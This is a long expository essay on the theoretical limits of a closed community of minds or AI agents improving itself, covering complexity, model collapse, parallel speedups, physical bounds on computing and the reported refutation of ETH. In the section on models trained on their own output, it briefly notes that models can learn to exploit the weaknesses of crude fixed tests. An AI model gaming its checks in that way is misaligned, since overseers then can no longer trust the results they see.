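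The proof uses the same method as Legg's theorem about powerful predictors. It considers a program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds one that some string x has complexity greater than L, and then prints x. If the theory's rules and the search take 5,000 bits, and writing the number L adds perhaps 20 more, then with L = 5,100 the program is shorter than L bits. If the program ever found such a proof, x would have a complexity below L, because the program prints it. The theory could also prove this by following the program's steps, and would contradict itself.

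The complexity of a million coin tosses is almost certainly far above 5,100 bits, but a community that uses this theory can never prove that, either for this sequence or for any successor.

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits proofs about complexity, and most of mathematics is about other things. Chaitin took it to mean that axioms cannot yield any theorem containing more information than they do, which goes too far. If s is a string of a million random digits, "s = s" is a theorem of ordinary arithmetic, and it is far more complex than the axioms.

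### Levin's forbidden information

Gödel hoped that his incompleteness theorems would not limit mathematicians. He wrote in 1961 that new axioms keep becoming evident from the meaning of the basic notions, in a way no machine can imitate, so every clearly posed yes-or-no question might still be solvable. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin tries to show that this hope fails whatever methods mathematicians use.

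Gödel's theorem shows that no program can complete arithmetic by adding axioms that settle every statement consistently. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist at Boston University, sees a gap in the usual argument from this theorem, because coin tosses can sometimes do what no program can if a task has many acceptable outcomes. He describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, but that anyone can complete with 99 per cent probability by tossing a coin to choose one axiom from each pair in a list. So a task that is impossible for every program may still be possible for a community that has other means.

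To close the gap for arithmetic, Levin uses the mutual information of two objects:

I(a : b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b)

The mutual information of two strings a and b is the number of bits saved by describing them together rather than separately. Two copies of the same million random digits share nearly all their information, while two separate series of coin tosses share almost none. Mutual information obeys conservation laws. No computation on a can increase its information about b by more than a constant that depends on the program. Random choices can increase it by more, but the chance of gaining k bits is about 2<sup>−k</sup>.

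The argument then has three steps:

1. **A password.** Levin picks a specific number, ρ. One example is, roughly, the probability that a program written by coin tosses halts. A short definition identifies ρ exactly, but its digits are random in the sense that no program much shorter than a run of them can print it.
2. **Every completion contains the password.** Levin proves that any consistent set of answers to all statements of n bits has nearly n bits of information about the first n digits of ρ. The answers need not even be true.
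3. **Nobody can get the password.** A program that tosses coins has a chance of only about 2<sup>−1,000</sup> of consistently settling every 1,000-bit statement.

The third step covers computation and chance, but not insight. For that Levin needs a physical assumption, the Independence Postulate. If an n-bit mathematical statement defines X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate Y in the physical world, then

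I(X : Y) < k + n + c

for some small constant c. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies this to an entire mathematical library. The library may hold trillions of bits, but a short address locates it, so it can contain only a little information about which statements of arithmetic are true. The same holds for everything that a community of mathematicians will ever publish. *Deep Π<sup>0</sup><sub>1</sub> Classes* (2014) draws the general conclusion that, if the postulate holds, no completion of arithmetic is physically obtainable.

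In support of the postulate, Levin argues that scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, and that the simplest models they use are deterministic or random. Neither kind of model increases information about a mathematical target. If insight increased it, the information would have to come from some elementary process that has no further explanation. Levin admits that nobody can rule out such a source. He compares the postulate to the impossibility of getting power from uniform heat, which physicists also accept without a proof.

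A defender of Lucas or Penrose would deny this assumption, and Levin has no proof against them. But they would need a source that supplies digits of ρ without end, which is much more than a few mathematicians with good judgement. The postulate allows ordinary insight, since it lets mathematicians settle any particular question and excludes only a method or tradition that settles them all. Levin's bound limits amounts of information, so it can exclude even a finite list of answers, which the Church-Turing thesis cannot do because every finite list is computable by some program that contains it.

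This limit still applies if the community is open to the world, because measurements and teachers are also part of the physical world. But it has very little bearing on other kinds of knowledge. Levin jokes that the truths of arithmetic contain little information about the stock market.

### Models that train on their own output

Hector Zenil applies a similar idea to language models in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). His argument concerns a series of models, each trained on a mixture of real data and text from the model before it. It assumes that:

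- training only teaches a model to match the distribution of its training data, as the usual next-word objective does;
- each model learns from a finite sample and can fit that sample closely;
- the share of real data, α, shrinks towards zero.

Zenil argues that under these conditions the models lose variety and drift from the truth. If a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences, a sample of a thousand sentences will miss it with probability 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A model that reproduces that sample will never output the fact, and neither will any later model. Small errors in averages also accumulate, because no real data correct them. Zenil adds that, by a standard theorem, processing a model's output cannot create information about the world that the model lacks.

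Earlier experiments had shown such losses. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on its own text and called the resulting decline "model collapse". By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reported that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from improving a model. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on introspection, interpret collapse as a loss of information that would harm even a system with a perfect model of itself.

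These results depend heavily on how the experimenters mixed real and synthetic data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stayed bounded if each generation added its synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing them. Zenil's own formulas also imply that collapse is avoidable. With no sampling error and a constant share α of real data, the error remaining after t generations is (1 − α)<sup>t</sup> of the original. If α is 10 per cent, about half a per cent of the error is left after 50 generations.

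In this idealized case, the share of real data can even shrink to zero without causing collapse. If the share is a half in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, the remaining error follows the same sequence and also goes to zero. For collapse to happen, the real data must disappear quickly, or each round of training must add new errors faster than the real data remove them.

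Researchers currently rely on a different remedy, checking the output before training on it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where no program can. They rank the checks from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and observe that self-improvement tends to be more successful with checks higher in the ranking. In one study they cite, nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency and style, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. Most of the surveyed papers are only months old, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers are trying than of what will last.

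Zenil accepts that collapse doesn't follow for a system with fixed rules and a reliable test, and calls such systems "externally anchored". But the anchor only has to be external to the model. A closed community can have a proof checker or the rules of a game from the start, and use them without taking in any outside data. So the argument establishes a limit only for communities that learn solely by imitating their own output, and leaves open what a closed community with a good checker can do.

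Zenil replies that no perfect checker exists for open-ended subjects. A checker that is itself a trained model can decay in the same way, and models can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a crude fixed test. He proposes systems that build explicit models of how something works, such as programs or equations, and test their consequences. He considers Fable and Astra, two recent systems from frontier developers, to be steps in this direction and no longer purely statistical language models. A transformer that learned to do all this internally would also qualify, so his conclusion is about a method of training and doesn't exclude neural networks.

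### Complexity is not skill

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself and trained a neural network on the results. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

By the log t bound, training added almost no information to AlphaZero. Its trained network has tens of millions of parameters, but anyone with the rules, the training program and a record of its random choices could reproduce them. A deterministic generator with a short seed could supply those choices, so a closed community could train the same way. The network's complexity would then hardly exceed that of the training program, even though that program couldn't win a game when it started. Perfect play has even lower complexity, because a very short program can describe it.

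In mathematics, for example, a short program can search through all proofs from the usual axioms until it finds a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because the program is short, the proof it prints has low complexity, although mathematicians needed more than 350 years to find one. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a blog post on this kind of challenge to self-improving minds, warns that the word "complexity" suggests a huge machine with countless gears, while its mathematical meaning is much narrower.

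Running time accounts for the difference. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, another online reply, points out that a universal interpreter has a small, fixed complexity but can run programs of any complexity. The argument against self-improvement then becomes the complaint that a machine can only build machines it could already simulate. The answer is that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

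In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth that takes this time into account. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs within a few bits of the shortest. A string that alternates 0 and 1 is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. Random digits are also shallow, because their shortest program just contains the digits and prints them. A table of perfect moves for chess endings is probably deep, because it follows from short rules but only after a long computation. Bennett's idea was that having a deep object saves the work of computing it again.

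A closed community can increase depth for as long as it runs, but not quickly, because Bennett proved that no fast process, even one that uses randomness, is likely to turn a shallow object into a much deeper one. Depth doesn't measure value, however, since the result of a long and pointless calculation can be as deep as a table of chess endings.

More recently, Marc Finzi and colleagues (*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026) proposed a way to measure how much a learner with limited time could learn from data. Of all the programs that can predict the data within a time limit, they choose the one that minimizes its own length plus the number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The program's length, which they call epiplexity, measures the structure that such a learner can find, and the number of correction bits measures what looks random to it.

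A pseudorandom generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits whose complexity is only a few hundred bits more than the generator's. But if the generator is secure, a learner without the time to recover the seed sees a million bits of noise with almost no structure. Records of expert chess games also come from short rules, but a learner can find openings, threats and plans in them. Deterministic computing can therefore create information for a learner with limited time, but not for one with unlimited time, which could work out the games for itself.

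Kolmogorov complexity therefore sets a real limit, but that limit is largely irrelevant to skill at chess, proving theorems, or any other task whose rules the community already has.

### What the world and other members add

The ceiling matters much more for facts that the starting program does not determine. For example, thinking about chess cannot reveal the mass of the electron. If a closed community's starting knowledge is equally consistent with two possible values, no computation it performs can show which is correct.

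Contact with the world removes this obstacle, and even a little contact can add far more complexity than thought does. A one-megabyte photograph holds about eight million bits, compared with the 130 bits that ten billion years of computing added above. Much of the photograph is noise, however, and a community could raise its complexity just as fast by tossing coins and storing the results. An experiment is more useful than coin tosses because its result shares information with something the community wants to know about.

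Selection by the outside world also supplies a little information. If a community makes 1,000 random variants of an agent and only one survives in the outside world, learning which one gives the community at most ten bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. If the community instead chooses a variant with its own test, it gains only what it could have computed anyway, though this may still save it a great deal of work.

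Zenil points out that a highly autonomous system need not be closed. A more capable system could design better experiments and build better instruments, and so learn more from the world with less human help. Lu counts these experiments and instruments as outside resources, whether or not a human supplies them.

A community starts with more information if its members differ. A thousand copies of a billion-bit agent have a joint complexity only about ten bits higher than one copy, enough to record how many there are. If each instead has 100 million bits of memories that no other member shares, the total is about 100 billion bits. Members can also know things together that none of them knows alone. Suppose one holds a string of random digits and another holds a message scrambled with those digits. Neither alone has any information about the message, but together they can read it. Their exchange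 creates no new information, because the community already contained the message.

Variety also slows the losses in self-training. If ten models each draw a separate sample of a thousand sentences, the chance that all ten miss the one-in-a-thousand fact is about 1 in 22,000. Zenil argues that an ensemble whose members learn only from one another still converges on a shared picture and loses whatever the group as a whole neglected.

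Members with the same blind spots also judge one another poorly. The same paper tests 26 versions of language models from five families on sequences of digits, and isolates the part of each model's predictions that no mixture of a set of reference rules could explain. These unexplained parts typically had a correlation of 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. Zenil treats this comparison as exploratory because he chose it after a different comparison had found no difference between families. If the result holds up, a community that wants its members to catch one another's mistakes should draw them from different families, but still expect some mistakes that they all make.

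## How much searching time and physics allow

A closed community can have all the information it needs for a skill, such as perfect chess, and still never acquire the skill because working it out would take too long. Extra members help, but how much depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem and how much of it they can do at the same time. Physics also limits the total amount of computation the community can do.

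### What a billion agents buy

Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. A method takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>3</sup>. It takes exponential time if each unit added to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes exponential time, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings.

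Suppose one agent can take 10<sup>18</sup> steps before a deadline, and a billion such agents share the work perfectly.

| Steps needed | Largest n for one agent | Largest n for a billion agents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> | About 32,000 times larger |
| n<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1,000 times larger |
| 2<sup>n</sup> | 59 | 89 | 30 more switches |

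A billion agents can cut the time a computation takes by at most a factor of a billion, since one machine could take their turns one after another. That speedup lets them solve problems up to 1,000 times larger in the same time if the running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, but it adds only about 30 yes-or-no choices to an exhaustive search, because each choice doubles the number of possibilities and 2<sup>30</sup> is about a billion.

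Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, but an exhaustive search could then cover only 33 more switches, because each added switch doubles the number of combinations.

### Problems that seem to need a search

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether n switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names at most three switches and a position for each, and at least one of them has to be in its named position. Anyone can quickly check a proposed setting, but the obvious way to find one that works is to try all 2<sup>n</sup>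 settings.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

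Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. The first is that many people have looked for a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem and failed. The second is that a single such method would make every problem in NP easy. He finds the second more persuasive but regards neither as a proof.

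Some other problems are known to take exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that one of them is deciding who can force a win in chess, generalized to boards of any size. No community of programs, however intelligent, will ever find a polynomial-time method for it. But the theorem is about perfect answers for every position as the board grows, and does not limit how well anyone can play on the ordinary board.

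### Work that members cannot share

The table assumes that the agents can divide the work perfectly. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much depends on the part that they can't divide. If a fraction p of the work can be shared among N agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 per cent of the work can be shared, a thousand agents finish it about 19.6 times as fast as one. A billion agents finish it about 20 times as fast, which is the limit for any number of agents.

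Some problems seem to require doing almost all the work in sequence. One example is finding the output of the last gate in a circuit where each gate combines the outputs of earlier gates. One agent can work through the gates in order in polynomial time. Nobody knows how a large group could finish dramatically sooner in every case, since a gate may have to wait for a long chain of others. The problem is P-complete, which means that if a polynomial number of processors could always solve it in time bounded by a power of log n, where n is the size of the input, the same would be true of every problem in P. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

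Cryptographers have built puzzles on the same idea. In 1999, Ronald Rivest published one that requires squaring a number about 80 trillion times in succession, keeping only a remainder each time. He expected it to take 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running one processor core for about three and a half years. A faster processor would have shortened the work, but as far as anyone knows, a thousand more of the same kind would not have.

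Distance also slows a group down. A signal takes at least 0.067 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth. That delay would feel like almost 19 hours to a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one. A large community of very fast minds would therefore have to work mostly in small, compact groups.

### Groups of AI agents against single ones

Experiments with language models show both gains and losses from dividing work. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several subagents working in parallel outscored a single agent by 90.2 per cent on its internal test of research tasks. One task, finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, splits naturally into separate searches. The group also used far more text than a single agent. On a related browsing test, Anthropic found that the amount of text used explained 80 per cent of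 the variation in performance, so the group's advantage may come largely from extra computation rather than cooperation.

In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues published a more controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with the same tools and standardized budgets. A team with a central coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where members could examine different figures separately. At a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Coordination also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks.

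Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported in February 2026 that he had set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass. When they began to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge task, every agent met the same error, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini then reorganized the work by having an existing compiler handle a random selection of the files. Each agent now met different errors, and having 16 of them helped again.

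His solution relied on a working compiler from outside, and the team's size mattered little until somebody found a way to split the task. These results also come from particular models, and stronger ones may coordinate better or gain less from working together. But better coordination can only raise p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel, and Amdahl's formula still limits the speedup.

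### What physics allows

One of several separate arguments for physical limits on computing comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. He argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory releases a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the Sun's output for a year could power about 4 × 10<sup>54</sup> erasures. If testing each candidate takes one erasure, that is enough for trying every setting of 181 on/off switches.

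Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so avoid this limit, although the machine then needs extra memory or time. A colder machine also has a lower minimum energy for each erasure.

In 1962, Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's relation between mass and energy with the quantum relation between energy and frequency, and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second. By his estimate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 10<sup>93</sup> bits in ten billion years, enough to try every setting of about 309 on-off switches. In 1998, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a related theorem, that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level takes a time of at least h/(4E) to change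 into a state completely distinguishable from its current one, where h is Planck's constant.

Researchers dispute whether that theorem limits computing speed. Stephen Jordan showed in 2017 that some idealized quantum systems can compute arbitrarily fast at a fixed energy, and argued that a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

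In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein concluded that the information in any region has a maximum, proportional to the region's radius times its energy. He reached this limit by studying what happens to the disorder of an object that falls into a black hole. An object of 1.5 kilograms that fits in a sphere ten centimetres in radius can hold at most about 4 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. This is vastly more than any brain or computer stores, but it is finite, so no community in a bounded region has unlimited memory like a Turing machine's.

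Seth Lloyd combined such limits in 2002 to estimate the computing capacity of the observable universe. He multiplied its energy by the time since the Big Bang and by the maximum number of operations per unit of energy and time. The result was about 10<sup>120</sup> operations on about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, not counting any information stored in gravity. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, any civilization can process only about 10<sup>120</sup> bits in the future.

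A computer that used the whole observable universe and tested one candidate per operation could test about 10<sup>120</sup> candidates. That is enough to search the settings of roughly 400 switches, since 2<sup>399</sup> is slightly more than 10<sup>120</sup>. Using a second universe would double the number of candidates, which would add only one switch. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm searches N candidates in about √N steps, which would raise the limit to about 800 switches. Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum method can do much better if all it can do is test candidates.

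Four hundred bits is about 50 characters of text, so a clerk who writes down every program in order would exhaust the universe's resources before finishing the programs that fit on one line. If a community ever finds a program for a superintelligent mind, it will almost certainly use a method other than trying every possibility.

### The fall of a hardness assumption

Nobody has proved that 3-SAT requires anything close to an exhaustive search. Theorists rely instead on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that for some c greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on some inputs with n switches. If c were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra switches.

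ETH is now probably false. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had found a method that takes 2<sup>O(n log log n/√log n)</sup> steps, where the O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. It also reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine the proof but warned that their involvement did not certify it.

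Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but he called the hypothesis "toast" in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He noted that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. By November, specialists were assuming that ETH was false. Two independent claims, a machine-checked proof, and simplified versions by people are strong evidence against ETH, although expert review was incomplete.

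The method works by splitting a puzzle that seems impossible to split. If 100 switches fell into two teams of 50, and no rule mentioned switches from both, two people could count the good settings for each team separately and multiply the results. In hard puzzles, rules connect switches everywhere. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate OpenAI's way around this with three switches and two rules:

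1. One rule is "switch 1 or switch 2" and the other is "switch 2 or switch 3". Five of the eight settings obey both. Switch 2 connects the rules, so the puzzle does not split.
2. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend, "(1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3". The count then becomes a formula in T, which works out as 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1, the second rule mentions only switch 3, and the puzzle splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the formula gives 3 × 1 = 3.
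4. The formula is a straight line. Its value and slope at T = 1 are therefore enough to work back to T = 0, where the blend is switch 2 again and the value is the true count, 5.

Larger puzzles need curves instead of lines, several values of T, and summaries such as "how many switches in team 3 are on" to carry information between teams. The algorithm has to balance the resources that each of these uses.

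This matters for theory but hardly changes what a community could compute. OpenAI didn't state the constant hidden in its general bound. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the bound would beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10<sup>126</sup> switches. They also extracted the constants from the sharper proof in OpenAI's appendix, which covers puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. That proof guarantees a gain only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can store about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, too few to hold such a puzzle. The algorithm might run faster than its guarantee, and better ones may follow, but OpenAI cautions that practical improvements "will require significant further research" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical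 Proofs and Results*).

The result also doesn't cover many problems. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many switches. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for several problems whose solutions must form a connected network.

An older, weaker assumption can replace ETH for most purposes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, it rules out any method that takes 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps, where c is a fixed exponent below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithm is slower than that, so it does not refute the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on ETH still hold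 under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. They also list even weaker assumptions to use if this one fails too.

ETH was one of three conjectures that failed. Theorists had also conjectured that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about n<sup>3</sup>. In October 2026, Anthropic announced methods that take n<sup>1.9992</sup> and n<sup>2.9995</sup> steps. For a list of a billion numbers, the first method saves less than 2 per cent of the steps if the constants are equal. But two years earlier, Gasarch had written that he believed all three conjectures, largely because so many people had tried and failed to beat them. A community's long record of failure is evidently weak evidence that no other community could succeed.

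AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of new limits. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a proof that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant, in a polynomial number of steps. Lean has accepted the proof, but Anthropic stated that no human mathematician had checked it. If correct, the proof would settle an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but not P versus NP itself.

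### Is learning a human-like mind intractable?

Even if exhaustive search is hopeless, a community might still produce a mind by training it on examples. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that this is intractable as well. They accept that minds may be computable. Their claim is that learning one from data would take an unaffordable amount of time, by the following argument:

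1. Human-like behaviour consists of situations paired with behaviours that a person might show in them. An engineer can draw examples from this distribution.
2. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method that takes polynomial time. The method has to output a program of limited size.
3. The program counts as a success if its behaviour is appropriate noticeably more often than random choice would be.
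4. Suppose a method succeeded whenever success was possible. It could then distinguish data that a short program explains perfectly from data on which no short program does noticeably better than chance. One would run the method on the data and test its program on new examples.
5. Making that distinction is known to be hard. A fast way to do it would give fast randomized methods for every problem in NP, which most theorists think impossible.
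6. Producing a human-like mind by learning from data is therefore intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built this way in the near future are at best "decoys". This conclusion is striking because the engineer's conditions are generous and the standard of success is low. The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the fifth step either, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time.

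The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones built to be hard. But human behaviour is one distribution, or a limited family of them, and the proof gives no reason to think that this family includes the hard ones.

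This objection succeeds. The proof uses no facts about people, so if it worked for human behaviour, it would also work for recognizing handwritten digits, which programs learn easily. The theorem is about the worst case, and the final step treats human behaviour as if it were the worst case.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the argument. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove something about it, and account for the built-in biases that make particular learning systems more likely to learn some patterns than others. Restricting the theorem to a hard subset of human behaviour would not remove the first barrier, because that subset would need a definition too.

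Defenders of the theorem could still ask what structure in human behaviour makes it learnable, because without an answer nobody has shown that learning it is tractable. The success of language models suggests that a good deal of this structure exists, but doesn't prove that all of human cognition has it. So we still don't know how much computation it takes to learn a mind.

### Why hard problems may not hold a community back

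A looser argument from complexity is common in debates about superintelligence. The essayist Gwern reconstructs it in *Complexity no Bar to AI* from writers such as Ramez Naam. The argument is that most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals. This brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run, so more intelligence changes little.

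Gwern disputes nearly every premise of this argument. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Mathematicians have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities, and for a map of 1,904,711 cities they have a tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. Planning programs routinely translate their tasks into logic problems with millions of true-or-false variables and solve them. A million variables have 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible settings, far too many to try, but regularities in real tasks let a program rule out almost all of them without checking each one.

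However, hard cases are not always rare. Cryptographers create them on purpose, because a cipher is useful only if a typical key is hard to find. If the cipher is well designed, more intelligence may not help an attacker guess the key. Gwern answers that a capable agent changes the problem. Intelligence agencies steal keys, tamper with hardware and exploit faulty software, which is usually easier than breaking the cipher itself.

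Accepting an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easy. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the abstract of a talk by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on a proof by OpenAI of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1 per cent of the equations in certain systems where some assignment satisfies 99 per cent. It follows that, for many optimization problems, improving on the best standard approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. These results again concern worst cases, so they don't contradict the results for maps of real cities.

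Gwern also argues that a small advantage can decide a competition, and that small advantages add up. In 2016, the best chess program had a rating that gave it an expected score of about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The calculation ignores draws, but it is right that a match favours the stronger player more than a single game does. The program would be the likely winner even though neither player could come close to solving chess.

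He also points to animals as evidence that the total gain can be large despite diminishing returns. A mouse has 71 million neurons and a cat 760 million, yet a cat does not seem eleven times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat, and they developed agriculture, built cities and visited the Moon. The comparison is rough, because neuron counts are a poor measure of ability and brains also differ in organization. But it is a good reason to think that further intelligence can matter even when each gain takes far more resources than the last.

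Gwern concludes that complexity theory tells us little about how capable an agent can become, except that it can't be omnipotent. That is fair for most practical abilities, but the limit is much tighter for tasks that require exact answers to problems without exploitable structure, and a community cannot overcome it by adding members.

### Evolution as a test case

Evolution produced human minds in a limited number of trials. Peter Crockford and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 10<sup>39</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> cells have ever lived on Earth. If each cell had tested a different candidate, evolution could have tried every combination of about 133 bits. The human genome contains about six billion bits, so evolution cannot have found it by anything like an exhaustive search.

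A search can be much faster if partly correct answers receive credit. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in 1986 with a program that looks for a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Random typing would need about 10<sup>40</sup> attempts, roughly the number of cells that have ever lived. His program repeatedly copied a string with occasional errors and kept the copy closest to the target. Starting from a random string, it reached the line in 43 generations. Dawkins noted that real evolution has no target, so the example shows only the effect of partial credit on a search.

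In some problems, a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. Suppose there are 400 switches, and an output is 1 if an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are on. A guess at the subset that includes one switch too many predicts the output correctly exactly half the time on random settings, the same as a guess that is wrong about every switch. In 2009 Leslie Valiant defined mathematically what evolution can achieve with a reasonable population size and number of generations, and proved that it can't learn functions of this kind. An engineer can find the subset in a fraction of a second from several hundred examples, by treating them as equations and solving them. A community that reasons can therefore solve some problems that blind variation and selection can't solve in a reasonable time.

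Evolution's success also suggests that minds are not like the secret subset, since simpler nervous systems were useful at every stage. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warned in 2012 that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to consider the question. We would see a success in our own past even if it took extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking at abilities that evolved more than once, because our existence requires them to have evolved only once. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their last common ancestors with us had much simpler brains, so an ordinary search seems able to find a good deal of intelligence. Language and science have appeared in only one lineage, so this evidence does not extend to them.

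## What a community can check but not find

A community can immediately check a proposed setting of 400 switches, even if it could never find the right one by trying them all. If it builds a mind that is better at finding answers, it can use that mind by checking each answer it receives. It does not have to understand the mind or certify it as an improvement, which no test can always do.

Some claims have no short evidence that others can check. A mind that has found a working setting can show it, but if it has found that no setting works, its only evidence may be the full list of 2<sup>400</sup> failures. In the 1980s, computer scientists discovered that others can often check such a claim by questioning the mind instead of reading the list.

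### Proof by questioning

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, which can toss coins but has only polynomial time. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The exchange counts as an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

- If the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules convinces the verifier with probability at least two thirds.
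- If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above one third, whatever it does.

Repeating the exchange makes the risk of error as small as the verifier likes.

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, lets a prover show how many settings obey a list of rules. Take the earlier puzzle with three switches and the rules "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". The prover claims that five of the eight settings obey both. Write x, y and z for the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The formula

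g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(y + z − yz)

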